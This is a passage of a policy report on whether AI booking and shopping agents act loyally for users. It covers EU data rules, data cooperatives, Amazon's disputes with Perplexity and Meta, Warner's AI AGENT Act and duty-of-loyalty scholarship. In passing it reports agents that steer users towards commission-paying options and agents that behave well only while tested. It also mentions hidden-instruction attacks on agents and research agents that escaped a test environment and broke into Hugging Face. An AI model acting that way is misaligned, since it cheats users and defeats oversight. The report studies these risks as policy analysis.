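National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, want a compromise. In the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a text from May, its presidency accepted voluntary registration but proposed functional separation, which would keep the activities apart within one company. It also said governments should be able to support intermediaries financially. An earlier draft required intermediaries to offer fair and transparent access, including on price, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

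EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*, from a network of digital-rights groups, warns that the official label for trusted intermediaries could come to mean little. The Commission concedes that its proposal could reduce oversight and users' trust, but thinks the effect will be small because the market is small. That reasoning fits the present market, but the change is meant to make the market grow.

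None of this is law yet, and the existing rules continue to apply until member states and the European Parliament agree. Member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament should settle its own position in February, after which the two sides will negotiate. A draft from two parliamentary committees contains further rules on data intermediation (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

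The current rules protect Ruth by stopping an intermediary from using her data to build a product that competes for her money. But they also stop a data cooperative from simply adding a booking agent to its service, which could extend members' control from their data to the agent. A functional separation would make it easier for a cooperative to add an agent, but also for a company that hopes to earn commissions.

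### Why do they run out of money?

Several foundations supported Driver's Seat, and public money paid for the ODI's pilots. Grants can fund building an app or writing a constitution before any member has paid. They seldom cover ten years of running a service, so the organisation then needs income from its members or from buyers of their data.

Based on the Commission's estimate, an intermediary would need 12,500 members paying €20 a year, or 125,000 paying €2, to cover fixed costs of €250,000. People have little reason to pay to join while a cooperative is small, because it has no bargaining power and few insights to offer. They also have a reason to let others pay, because non-members would probably benefit too if a cooperative persuaded an airline to stop using travellers' data against them.

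Selling data brings in less than founders tend to expect. Primavera de Filippi, one of the sixteen experts Nicole and colleagues interviewed for the January report, says individual data are not a good business. Collective data are better, but buyers have to trust that they are accurate. The control that attracts Ruth to a cooperative also makes its data less attractive to large buyers, who want complete, consistent records on many people. Members who control their own data can share some fields, leave others out and withdraw later.

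A shortage of money can also set the managers' interests against the members'. Suppose the cooperative's only serious customer is an airline that wants to study what travellers will pay. The managers can remove the names, take the fee and keep the cooperative running. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan's model shows how this could hurt every member even if no personal record is leaked.

The Credit Union Data Exchange illustrates how this might happen, though there is no sign that it has harmed anyone. It is a cooperative of American credit unions, which are financial cooperatives with about 142 million members between them. As Nicole and colleagues describe it, the exchange removes identifying details, pools the data and lets approved outsiders, including investors and retailers, use the results. It pays part of the income to the credit unions. Its board is made up of credit union leaders only, so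 an ordinary customer can influence it only by voting for the board of her own credit union. A retailer might use the pooled data to open a shop where people need one or to work out where it can raise its prices.

### Replies from the cooperatives' supporters

Project Liberty's institute published both reports with the Decentralization Research Center. Both organisations campaign for alternatives to the large platforms, but the reports are frank about the difficulties. In the January report, Mallory Knodel of the Social Web Foundation calls data cooperatives "mostly theoretical". The report's main response is that a cooperative should stop treating data as a product to sell and instead offer a useful service, such as advice based on members' combined knowledge.

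This reply is convincing, and the cases support it. Salus had little to offer once buyers declined. Driver's Seat's services were useful enough that someone else kept them running when the cooperative couldn't.

In July, Nicole and colleagues added that cooperatives can stay small and share their systems, as more than 900 rural electric cooperatives do across over half of US land. Sharing would help with costs, but it would help less with bargaining, because a buyer can bypass a federation that represents only a small share of the people the buyer wants to study.

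They also suggest that established cooperatives, such as credit unions and farmers' cooperatives, add data services for their existing members. This could solve the participation problem, since nobody has to be persuaded to join something new, but a member who joined for a cheap loan may never notice a vote on data.

Finally, they reply that governments should help. Rural electric cooperatives spread in the 1930s with federal loans, and farm cooperatives received favourable tax and antitrust rules. But those cooperatives also sold something people would pay for every month, and electricity is much easier to sell than control of data. The evidence that newer data cooperatives can do the same is weak, partly because their own founders and executives wrote the case studies in the July report.

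### Paying people in tokens

Some projects try to attract members with tradable tokens. On Vana, the network whose foundation began the PDPP standard, people contribute data to a shared pool and receive tokens in return. The tokens can carry votes on how the pool uses the data and a claim on its income. Early contributors may therefore earn something before the pool has a customer, which helps with the slow start that causes many cooperatives to fail.

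But the token's price can rise because traders expect it to rise, so a pool can be popular even if nobody wants its data. Paying for contributions also encourages people to submit copied or invented records, which the pool must spend money to check. Most importantly for Ruth, tying votes to tokens instead of giving each member one vote lets an investor who has contributed no data buy enough tokens to approve a licence that most contributors would refuse.

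### A cooperative that runs the agent

An agent could be the service that data cooperatives have lacked, because people already pay for agents and use them often. It would also extend members' control well beyond their data. A cooperative that ran Ruth's booking agent would write its standing instructions, choose its search tools and decide whether the agent could accept commissions. Those three things and her memory are four of the five that determine which ticket she gets. The fifth, the model, would usually still come from an outside provider, with whatever preferences its training had given it.

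The cooperative could also hire an operator instead of building an agent. Ruth can't negotiate the terms of a $20 subscription, but a cooperative with 20,000 members could demand a contract that bans commissions and lets an auditor read the agent's instructions. If each member is worth $100 to the operator, losing the contract would cost it $2 million. The members would leave together, so they wouldn't each have to notice that something was wrong.

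Pooled receipts would help the cooperative notice differences between agents that a single member could not. Suppose one agent books a partner airline for 20% of its users and another does so for 25%. Ruth could not detect this from her own trips, but with about 1,100 comparable bookings from each agent, the cooperative would have an 80% chance of finding the difference. The two agents might simply have different kinds of customers, so the cooperative should then send both of them identical test requests. Such comparisons are probably the best way for collective control of data to improve loyalty, and they require only a modest number of members.

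Cooperatives that run personal agents are hard to find. The closest example that Nicole and colleagues describe is the National Information Solutions Cooperative, which more than 950 American utility and broadband cooperatives own and control. It already supplies their billing software and is now adding AI to predict equipment failures and deal with customers. This shows that cooperatives can pay for AI jointly. But these tools serve the utilities, and a household disputing its bill would be the opposing party.

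Member ownership wouldn't remove every conflict of interest. If each of 20,000 members booked one flight a year at a $40 commission, the cooperative could earn $800,000, more than twice the Commission's estimate of an intermediary's fixed costs. The board of a struggling cooperative might well recommend accepting the commissions, and members might vote in favour to keep their fees low.

The cooperative could even steer Ruth's choices to benefit other members. Suppose it negotiates a group fare of $700 with one airline, available only if members fill a certain number of seats. Most members save money, but Ruth could fly with another airline for $640, and the agent has a reason not to tell her. A loyal agent would show her the cheaper ticket even if the group might then lose its discount.

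## Can platforms refuse an agent that the user controls?

Suppose Ruth joins a travellers' cooperative that runs its own booking agent. The agent takes no commissions, follows her rule about the cheapest fare, and reads its memory from her own data store. But it still has to buy the ticket from somebody. If the airline's website blocks the agent, Ruth can book by hand or use the airline's own agent.

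Large platforms already turn agents away. Their disputes with agent companies determine which agents a person can use at all, but they aren't about who controls the person's data or how loyally an agent behaves once a site has let it in. Even a loyal agent can't do much for Ruth if sellers won't deal with it.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI start-up, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It includes an optional assistant that can shop on a website through the user's account. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow such an assistant in its store.

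Much of the dispute concerned the user-agent string, which a browser sends to each website to identify its software. Amazon wanted the string from Perplexity's Comet browser to show when the assistant was active. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome. Perplexity had a reason not to label its agent, because Amazon would have used the label to block it, but a shop also has good reason to distrust software that passes itself off as a person.

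Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended that order and then cancelled it on 4 August.

The hacking law punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the customer accesses Amazon, because the browser on the customer's computer contacts Amazon's servers, Perplexity's servers never do, and the assistant is a tool rather than a person. The law is also mainly a criminal statute, and courts resolve its ambiguities against liability. On Amazon's reading, prosecutors might have been able to charge ordinary customers with helping Perplexity break in.

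Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. A software industry association supported Amazon and complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief against Amazon's position, called the ruling legally and technically correct. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's request on 10 September.

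The ruling gives Ruth less than it seems to, because it decided only whether Amazon could get a ban while the case continues. Smith left open whether Perplexity might be liable on different facts or under other laws. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. So Amazon probably can't use hacking law against an agent like Comet, but the decision doesn't require it to let one in.

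Ten days after the court's refusal, Amazon began blocking Muse, a new personal agent from Meta, having first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the service (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that customers who send Muse to the store now see a notice that it is not authorized, and that Amazon is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. In October, Amazon blocked Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's SpaceX. DoNews' *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026) describes a customer whose screen warned that further access by the agent would breach the terms he had accepted. Musk advised having the agent shop somewhere else.

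That advice is reasonable for someone buying a kettle, which many shops sell, but it doesn't help someone whose order history, returns and subscriptions are all on Amazon. She can export some of those records, but she can't make Amazon accept her agent. She can still use Amazon's own assistant.

An agent that a seller refuses might not have been loyal to its user anyway. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a customer who sent Muse to Amazon would have avoided Amazon's conflict of interest but might have been exposed to Meta's.

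### The Doubao phone

In December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a ZTE phone. The assistant worked through the phone's operating system. It read the screen and simulated taps, so it could compare prices in several shopping apps without their cooperation.

Within days, users reported that WeChat, the dominant Chinese messaging app, was logging them out. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay also obstructed the assistant. ByteDance withdrew the WeChat feature and then stopped the assistant from operating banking apps, payment apps and some games. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no special measures and that its existing security checks might have reacted.

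That explanation is plausible, because malware that empties bank accounts also reads screens and simulates taps. WeChat also had good reason to object because an agent that reads Ruth's messages sees what her friends wrote, and they never agreed to share it with the agent's operator.

A shopping app has a weaker case for refusing price comparisons. In January 2026 Alibaba connected its assistant, Qwen, to Taobao and Alipay. Customers could therefore use an agent in those apps, but only one that belonged to the seller.

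### Are the platforms' reasons good ones?

Security is the reason platforms give most often. Amazon says Muse captures customers' login details, while Meta says it keeps them in secure storage that the AI never has access to. Both statements could be true, since Meta's systems could hold a password that the model can't read. The safety of this arrangement depends on how well Meta protects the storage, which Amazon can't inspect.

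In the Perplexity case, Smith found Amazon's evidence of danger limited. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity said it had since dealt with the risks, and that the expert couldn't fully reproduce them. But Dylan Liu's tests with hidden instructions showed that the general danger is real. An attacker who found a trick that worked on one popular agent could use it on all that agent's customers.

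Amazon also argued that Comet's assistant might not find the customer the best price, delivery method or product. This argument concerns the assistant's competence, and Amazon makes it while selling advertising in its own assistant. Smith considered the harm rather abstract, partly because customers had chosen the assistant and might well blame it for a bad purchase.

The load that agents put on servers is a simpler problem. An agent can check a price thousands of times an hour, and the platform has to pay for the servers that handle those requests. But the platform can limit requests or charge for them, so the load hardly justifies banning agents.

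Amazon told the court that it has to filter out agents' visits before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Filtering costs something, but much less than losing the advertisers would. TechSpot puts Amazon's advertising revenue last year at $68 billion, about a tenth of its total. Atkins (2026) reported in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that Perplexity argued Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads.

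An agent that skips sponsored listings is doing what Ruth wants, so the store's lost advertising revenue is no reason for her to accept the ban. But the loss could still cost her money. If advertising helps pay for low prices and fast delivery, a store where many shoppers use agents might have to raise its prices or charge agents for access.

Outsiders can't tell how much each reason matters to Amazon. But its spokesman told Forbes that outside applications should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Under that principle, Amazon could refuse an agent even if it were perfectly secure, openly labelled and cheap to serve.

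### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed that the largest platforms should not get to decide whether to refuse an agent that the user controls. He published a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, as part of a package described in his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The bill extends an idea from his ACCESS Act of 2019, which Congress never passed. That act would have let people appoint an outside service to manage their social media settings.

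The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would give people a right to appoint a "custodial user agent". This is software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on her behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The agent could shop, post, manage her other interactions and change her account settings.

The platforms it covers are consumer services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. They can be in retail, communications, social media, personal finance or AI, so a popular chatbot would have to admit outside agents. Amazon is well above the threshold, but most banks, hotels and smaller shops are below it. The airline in Ruth's $640 example might be too, in which case it could go on refusing her agent.

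A covered platform would have to maintain an interface through which agents can act "on the same terms as a user", and publish the documentation that developers need. If it gave its own agent a connection, it would have to offer competitors an equivalent one. It could not change the interface or its terms to shut competitors out. But an agent would get no more access than its user has, so the platform could keep its private data on products and customers for its own assistant.

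The draft takes most of the platforms' complaints seriously:

| Platform's concern | What it could do | Limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Refuse agents that are unregistered or repeatedly facilitate fraud | A single incident isn't enough |
| Security and privacy | Set standards and refuse agents that fail them | It must file the standards publicly, explain each refusal and allow 14 days to fix the problem, and the operator can appeal |
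| Load | Limit requests, or charge for heavy use | Fees must be proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of giving access |
| Lost advertising | Nothing specific | The fee rule doesn't mention lost income |

A platform would no doubt argue that lost advertising revenue is a cost of giving agents access. If regulators accepted that, the access fee could be high enough to keep most independent agents out.

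### What the agent's operator would owe

In return for access, the operator, which the bill calls a "custodial user agent provider", takes on duties to the user. The agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause her foreseeable harm, or go against her directions or reasonable expectations. It must show the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records of what it does, and get her specific permission before passing its authority to another agent. No contract or consent checkbox can waive these duties.

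Under a separate clause on data control, the agent may collect, use and share her data only as reasonably necessary for the task, and never for advertising, behavioural profiling or sale. A personal data store can only record promises, such as a promise to use her trip data for only one booking. This clause would make some of them legal duties.

Suppose Ruth's agent buys the $790 ticket because the airline pays the agent's operator $40. The self-dealing clause literally covers only benefits to the agent, which is software and has no use for money, but a court would probably extend it to the operator. The clause on foreseeable harm should cover the purchase anyway, since Ruth loses $150.

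The commission would stay legal. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office says operators could earn money from user fees, ads matched to the context, and possibly affiliate links, as long as the agent doesn't put its own interests above the consumer's. Someone would therefore have to show that the $40 changed the agent's choice. The required records might not show this, because the draft requires a record of the actions an agent took and doesn't mention the options it passed over.

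### The registry and the standards

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, would keep a register of operators. An operator would have to register before its agents use a platform's interface, and the FTC could let it self-certify. The FTC or an approved certifier would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration, so under the draft an agent could apparently shop for months before anyone had examined it.

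Certifiers would publish standards and periodically assess agents. A certified agent would be presumed to comply unless evidence showed otherwise. Certifiers could not belong to an operator or platform, or get most of their revenue from a single one. They could still earn all their income from the industry, and a strict certifier might lose customers to a lenient one.

The draft also counts people who run an agent for themselves as providers, so if Ruth ran OpenClaw at home, she would have to register with a federal agency before the agent could use Amazon's interface. A short online form might be tolerable, but a security review would deter most people from running their own agent, which is the only arrangement in which nobody else writes the agent's instructions.

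The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days to identify open protocols, or to write model standards where none exist. These protocols or standards would cover shopping, messaging, social media, personal finance and AI services. They would have to let a platform verify who an agent is, what its user has allowed and whether the user has withdrawn permission. They would also have to support records that an auditor can check.

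The FTC would enforce the Act and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, so steering a million customers could be very expensive. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue.

The bill, S. 5051, has not become law. The U.S. Senate's record of its introduction lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that it was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and someone would have to reintroduce it.

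### Could anyone certify a loyal agent?

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, thinks the bill depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), she accepts that a record of an agent's goals and reasoning might expose a "double agent" that works for the platform. But models' explanations of their actions aren't reliable, and when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to the one responsible.

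She partly answers this herself by arguing that a law can come before the technology if institutions are strong enough to force progress, for example by funding research on auditing and requiring standards.

A certifier can also test for steering without knowing why an agent bought the $790 ticket. It can repeat Wu and colleagues' flight test on the agent and count the purchases. Certifiers could start doing this now for flights and other goods that are easy to compare, though an agent that recognised the test could behave well only while being tested.

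Goodman's point about the user's interests is harder to answer. People want a good price, but also quality, status and a clear conscience, and an agent often has to guess how much each matters. An honest wrong guess can look like favouritism. If Ruth's agent says it chose the $790 airline because she seemed to value comfort, the FTC would struggle to prove otherwise from one booking. That excuse would be less believable if she had written down her preference in her own data store, which is one way control of data could help enforce a duty of loyalty.

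The draft bill also leaves unclear whether its duties bind the platforms' own agents. Goodman reads the bill as requiring Amazon to make Alexa serve the customer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads it as written on the assumption that people get their agents from outside companies. The draft's wording favors Goodman's reading, since it refers to custodial agents "provided by a large online platform provider". But registration is a condition of using the outside interface, which Amazon's assistant doesn't need, so Amazon might argue that its assistant isn't a custodial agent. The final text should settle this, because many people will use whichever agent is already on the site.

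The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine objects that the bill doesn't specify whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the operator bears the loss if an agent asked for "a good hotel in New York" books a far more expensive one than the user expected. The bill only requires the FTC to set up a working group on harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes. The firm also warns that sellers will try to influence agents, and that regulators may find it hard to separate advertising from manipulation.

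Compulsory access might also give attackers more ways into a platform. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The roughly 700 agents involved were advanced research models rather than shopping assistants, so the incident supports strict identity checks and quick revocation of access more than it supports keeping out every outside agent. Warner's office responds similarly to the fear of malicious apps, saying that an agent would have to register before getting access.

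Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill would send agents through a separate interface, while Comet works inside the customer's own browser. A separate interface would solve the labelling problem, because an agent could identify itself without giving the platform an excuse to refuse it. But platforms might then be more willing to block browser agents, and Ruth would depend on the quality of an interface built by a company that would rather she didn't use it.

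Goodman notes that the EU's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest platforms to let other companies' products work with theirs, but that the rules have proved difficult to enforce against Apple and Meta. In the United States, the FTC would enforce such rules, and the president can now dismiss its commissioners after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). A register of approved agents is useful to a neutral regulator, but a regulator that took orders from the White House could use it to favour some companies over others.

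### What happened with bank data

Banks have already had a similar dispute with budgeting apps, which used to ask customers for their online banking passwords, log in as them and copy the figures from the screen. Banks called this unsafe, with some justification, but they were also reluctant to help companies that might take their customers.

Regulators in Britain and the European Union made access compulsory. The British competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to build a common interface, which opened in January 2018. That month, EU rules began to require banks to give licensed companies access to payment accounts at the customer's request. Banks couldn't insist on a contract first, so they had little chance to charge for basic access.

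EU security rules made customers confirm their identity with the bank every 90 days to keep an app connected, and app companies complained that many people stopped using their apps as a result. The EU later extended the period to 180 days. Even a sensible security check can drive customers back to the bank's own app, and an agent that had to ask Ruth to log in again before every purchase would be much less useful.

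Fees caused more trouble in the United States. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that required banks to share data and forbade them to charge for it. Banks sued at once, and in 2025 the Bureau reopened the rule. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, told the companies that carry data between banks and apps that it would start charging them. The bank complained that these companies queried its systems heavily even when customers weren't using the apps. Plaid, one of the largest of these companies, agreed to pay in September 2025.

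Warner's draft compromises by allowing access fees but tying them to cost. That seems sensible, although the FTC would regularly face disputes about what access costs. Shops would probably resist harder than banks did, because a bank loses little when a customer reads her balance in another app, while Amazon loses a chance to show ads each time an agent goes straight to the cheapest product.

The British and European licences made it safer to connect an outside app to a bank account, mainly by checking the company's security and finances, but they didn't make the app loyal to its user. A licensed budgeting app can read every payment its customer makes, with her full consent, and then recommend the credit card that pays the app's company the most.

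## Can a legal duty of loyalty do what control of data cannot?

A budgeting app's licence covers its access to data, but not the advice it gives. A duty of loyalty, which is a legal obligation to act in another person's interest and avoid undisclosed conflicts of interest, would cover the advice. Even if Ruth's travel records stayed on the operator's servers, the operator would still be accountable for buying her the $790 ticket.

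Congress has not imposed a duty of loyalty on the companies behind personal agents, although Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would. Legal scholars have debated a similar duty for more than ten years, and their first versions were about data.

### From protecting data to loyal design

Doctors and lawyers learn private information about their patients or clients and may not use it against those people's interests. The law calls them fiduciaries and holds them to duties of loyalty and care because someone has trusted them with something valuable. *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014) proposed treating some online companies as "information fiduciaries", which would not be allowed to use customers' personal information against them, even if their terms of service made no such promise.

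Balkin proposed these duties partly to address a constitutional problem. An American company can argue that the First Amendment protects its right to disclose what it knows about people. A doctor generally has no such right to reveal a patient's secrets, and Balkin reasoned that a company in a similar relationship might not have one either. The company's duties would be lighter than a doctor's and would depend on the service. Companies might accept them voluntarily in return for tax incentives or legal immunities.

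An operator would breach Balkin's duty if it read in Ruth's memory that she once paid $1,100 and offered her the $790 ticket for that reason. It would probably not breach the duty by putting its partner airline first for everybody, since that requires no information about her.

Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, closed much of this gap. Their duty forbids a company to design tools or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it. The duty arises when a company invites trust, controls what people see and do through its service, and has users who have made themselves vulnerable by relying on it. A booking agent seems to meet all three conditions.

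Richards and Hartzog chose "best interests" over obedience because most people can't give a technology company expert instructions. They compare the duty to that of a trustee managing a teenager's money, who may refuse to buy a sports car and pay for education instead. That freedom is riskier in an agent, because an operator could claim that the $790 ticket was in Ruth's best interests because she looked tired. Obedience protects her better where she has given a clear instruction, such as to buy the cheapest ticket that gets her there by Friday.

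Critics also call the duty vague. Richards and Hartzog reply that negligence law is vague too, and that courts have made it clearer case by case. In *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, Hartzog and Richards (2022) suggest that lawmakers could also add specific rules for five activities: collection, personalization, gatekeeping, influencing and mediation. They also suggest a rebuttable presumption, under which the law assumes that a suspicious practice is disloyal unless the company shows otherwise. This could help Ruth a great deal, because she has little chance of proving what went on inside the operator's software.

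### Can a company be loyal to users and paid by advertisers?

*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) makes the best-known objection to Balkin's idea. Khan and Pozen's *Symposium*, a shorter version for a law blog, focuses on Facebook. Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. The company also has little financial reason to put users first, since only advertisers pay it. Changing that would mean dismantling its advertising model, a step Balkin had ruled out.

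Khan and Pozen also doubted the value of comparing platforms to doctors. A doctor needs private information to treat a patient, while Facebook could connect people without tracking them. Patients broadly understand what they have agreed to, but surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know it collected data to classify their interests. Khan and Pozen feared that a fiduciary duty would distract lawmakers from the platforms' business model and market power.

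Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, answers the point about shareholders. Delaware corporate law, which Khan and Pozen relied on, lets directors pursue profit only within the law. Directors who deliberately make a company break its obligations can be liable even if the breach was profitable. Financial companies have long owed duties to both clients and shareholders, and Tuch finds no sign that courts treat those duties as incompatible. Richards and Hartzog add that a federal duty would override conflicting state law, as the federal minimum wage does.

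Tuch seems to be right about the law, but companies still have a financial incentive to be disloyal. Tuch argues that fiduciary duties are most valuable where the temptation is strong. That is true only if a tempted company expects to be caught, and it is hard to see when an agent is steering its user. Richards and Hartzog accept that their duty might destroy some businesses. They write that targeted advertising could continue if it served users, but if loyalty ended markets that serve advertisers and users at once, "so be it".

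Some of the objections are weaker for personal agents than for Facebook. An agent that books Ruth's flight exercises judgment on her behalf and needs some private information to do it, much as a human travel agent does. She also knows what task she has given it. But the objection about money still applies fully to an agent funded by advertising or commissions.

### Stanford's proposal for agents

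In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief that Stanford HAI published in August, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose placing the duty on both the provider and the operator. They think agency law, which requires human agents to be loyal to the people they act for, probably doesn't cover AI agents. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so the software can't owe a duty, and it has no money to pay damages. The companies are unlikely to count as Ruth's agents either, because agency requires her to have direct control over what the agent does. Congress or a regulator would have to create the duty.

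It would consist of at least four obligations:

| Obligation | What it would mean for Ruth's flight |
|---|---|
| Disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent | The operator tells her that the $790 airline pays it $40 |
| Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests | The agent doesn't choose the $790 ticket for the sake of the $40 |
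| Use data from the task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to more | The operator doesn't sell her itinerary or train a model on it |
| Get consent before certain high-stakes actions | Perhaps nothing for a flight, but the agent would ask before moving her savings |

Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think disclosure is enough, because a user may never see the options that the agent rejected. Salvi and colleagues' book experiment supports their conclusion, since a warning and "Sponsored" labels barely reduced sales of the sponsored titles. The second obligation concerns loyalty most directly.

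The third obligation concerns control of data. The authors compare it with the rule that a lawyer may not trade shares using a client's secrets, which the lawyer breaks even if the client loses nothing. A user-held store can keep data from an operator, but this obligation would apply after the operator has read the data.

Under the proposal, a company would owe the duty only when its agent acts with delegated authority, and only within the delegated task. If Ruth asked a chatbot for advice and then booked the flight herself, the duty might not apply. The proposal is modeled on a 1974 pensions law that makes companies fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions.

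Genasci Smith and colleagues would also begin with health care and finance, where companies already have duties to patients and clients. That is politically sensible, but it would at first leave out Ruth's flight and one of their own examples, an agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones.

In the meantime, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Under its endorsement guidelines, companies should disclose ties that affect a recommendation's credibility, which in theory includes recommendations by agents. But its 2024 cases against AI companies, such as the one against the "AI lawyer" DoNotPay, were about exaggerated marketing and didn't test whether favouring a partner is unfair to the user.

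### Why lawsuits wouldn't be enough

Users seldom notice a breach of loyalty, and each one usually costs them little, so Genasci Smith and colleagues don't expect private lawsuits to hold companies to account. Suppose the operator earns $40 by steering Ruth and has to repay her $150 if she sues and wins. Ignoring legal costs, steering stays profitable unless more than about 27% of steered customers win repayment. In the book experiment, only 22% of people noticed any bias when a chatbot actively recommended sponsored books, and few people who notice a $150 loss will hire a lawyer.

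Fixed damages of $2,000 for each breach would reduce the necessary share to 2%. Class actions could also combine many small losses, provided someone discovers one of them. Existing privacy laws help little. Most of the new state laws make exceptions for targeted advertising and give individuals no right to sue, according to *Data Controllers as Data Fiduciaries*.

Richards and Hartzog's proposed duty of loyalty would make it easier for users to sue. American federal courts require a concrete injury, which many privacy claims fail to show. Courts have recognised disloyalty as a wrong for hundreds of years, so a breach could count as an injury in itself. Ruth's $150 loss is already concrete enough, so the rule would help her more if the operator had sold her itinerary without causing her a measurable loss.

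Genasci Smith and colleagues also want public enforcement. They propose that companies report harmful incidents to the FTC, including when an agent books a costly partner hotel. This would work well for accidents that users complain about, such as deleted emails, but less well for steering, because the operator would have to report conduct that it had profited from and that nobody else had noticed.

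### What companies promise now

A company could promise loyalty in its terms without a new law. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on 19 April and found that none accepts a duty of loyalty. OpenAI expressly denies being the user's agent in its business agreement. The consumer terms contain no such express denial, but the companies reach a similar result by disclaiming warranties, limiting liability and telling users not to rely on what the service produces. Users on a paid plan get more use of the model, but the legal terms are the same.

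Under Anthropic's terms, for example, the user is responsible for "all Actions" and should not rely on them without checking. Having to check removes some of the benefit of delegating a task. The terms also cap Anthropic's liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer paid in the previous six months. For somebody paying $20 a month, the cap would be $120, less than Ruth lost on one ticket.

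An operator that builds its agent on one of these models could offer better terms of its own. Greenwood points to companies that sell software to law firms. Under *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 case, a lawyer's communications with an outside helper can remain confidential if the helper acts as the lawyer's agent. The software companies often agree to a limited role as agent, with strict confidentiality, because law firms couldn't safely use their software otherwise. Greenwood concludes that the weaker consumer terms are a market choice. This is fair, though a law firm has far more power to demand good terms than Ruth.

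### Testing an agent against a contract

Greenwood wanted promises specific enough to check, so he wrote a sample contract between a user and an operator. It requires the agent to act on requests, stay within its authority, take care, disclose conflicts of interest, and not base recommendations on payments from sellers. A second file lists the user's permissions. In the test, these let the agent spend up to $200 per purchase at approved sellers but did not let it sign up for subscriptions that renew automatically.

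OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, answered 47 requests with these duties and permissions as its standing instructions. Simple programs checked the replies against particular duties, and a larger model, GPT-4o, judged each reply as a whole.

| Check | Consumer requests passed | Business requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the user a chance to confirm or correct a purchase | 40 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
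| Kept a seller's payment from influencing the choice | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Put the law above company policy | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Reply acceptable as a whole | 33 of 40 | 7 of 7 |

The result in the first row is inflated because replies that involved no purchase also passed. The check comes from a model law, enacted by American states, under which people may be able to cancel an electronic transaction if the system gave them no chance to correct an error. This protects against mistakes, but an agent that asks "Shall I book this flight for $790?" gives Ruth a chance to confirm without telling her about the $640 flight.

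Only three of the 47 requests tested a conflict of interest, the main concern of a duty of loyalty. An agent that gave in to the seller's payment half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of passing all three. One of the actual passes is also doubtful, because the program accepted a response that recommended three televisions without mentioning the affiliates the agent was supposed to disclose.

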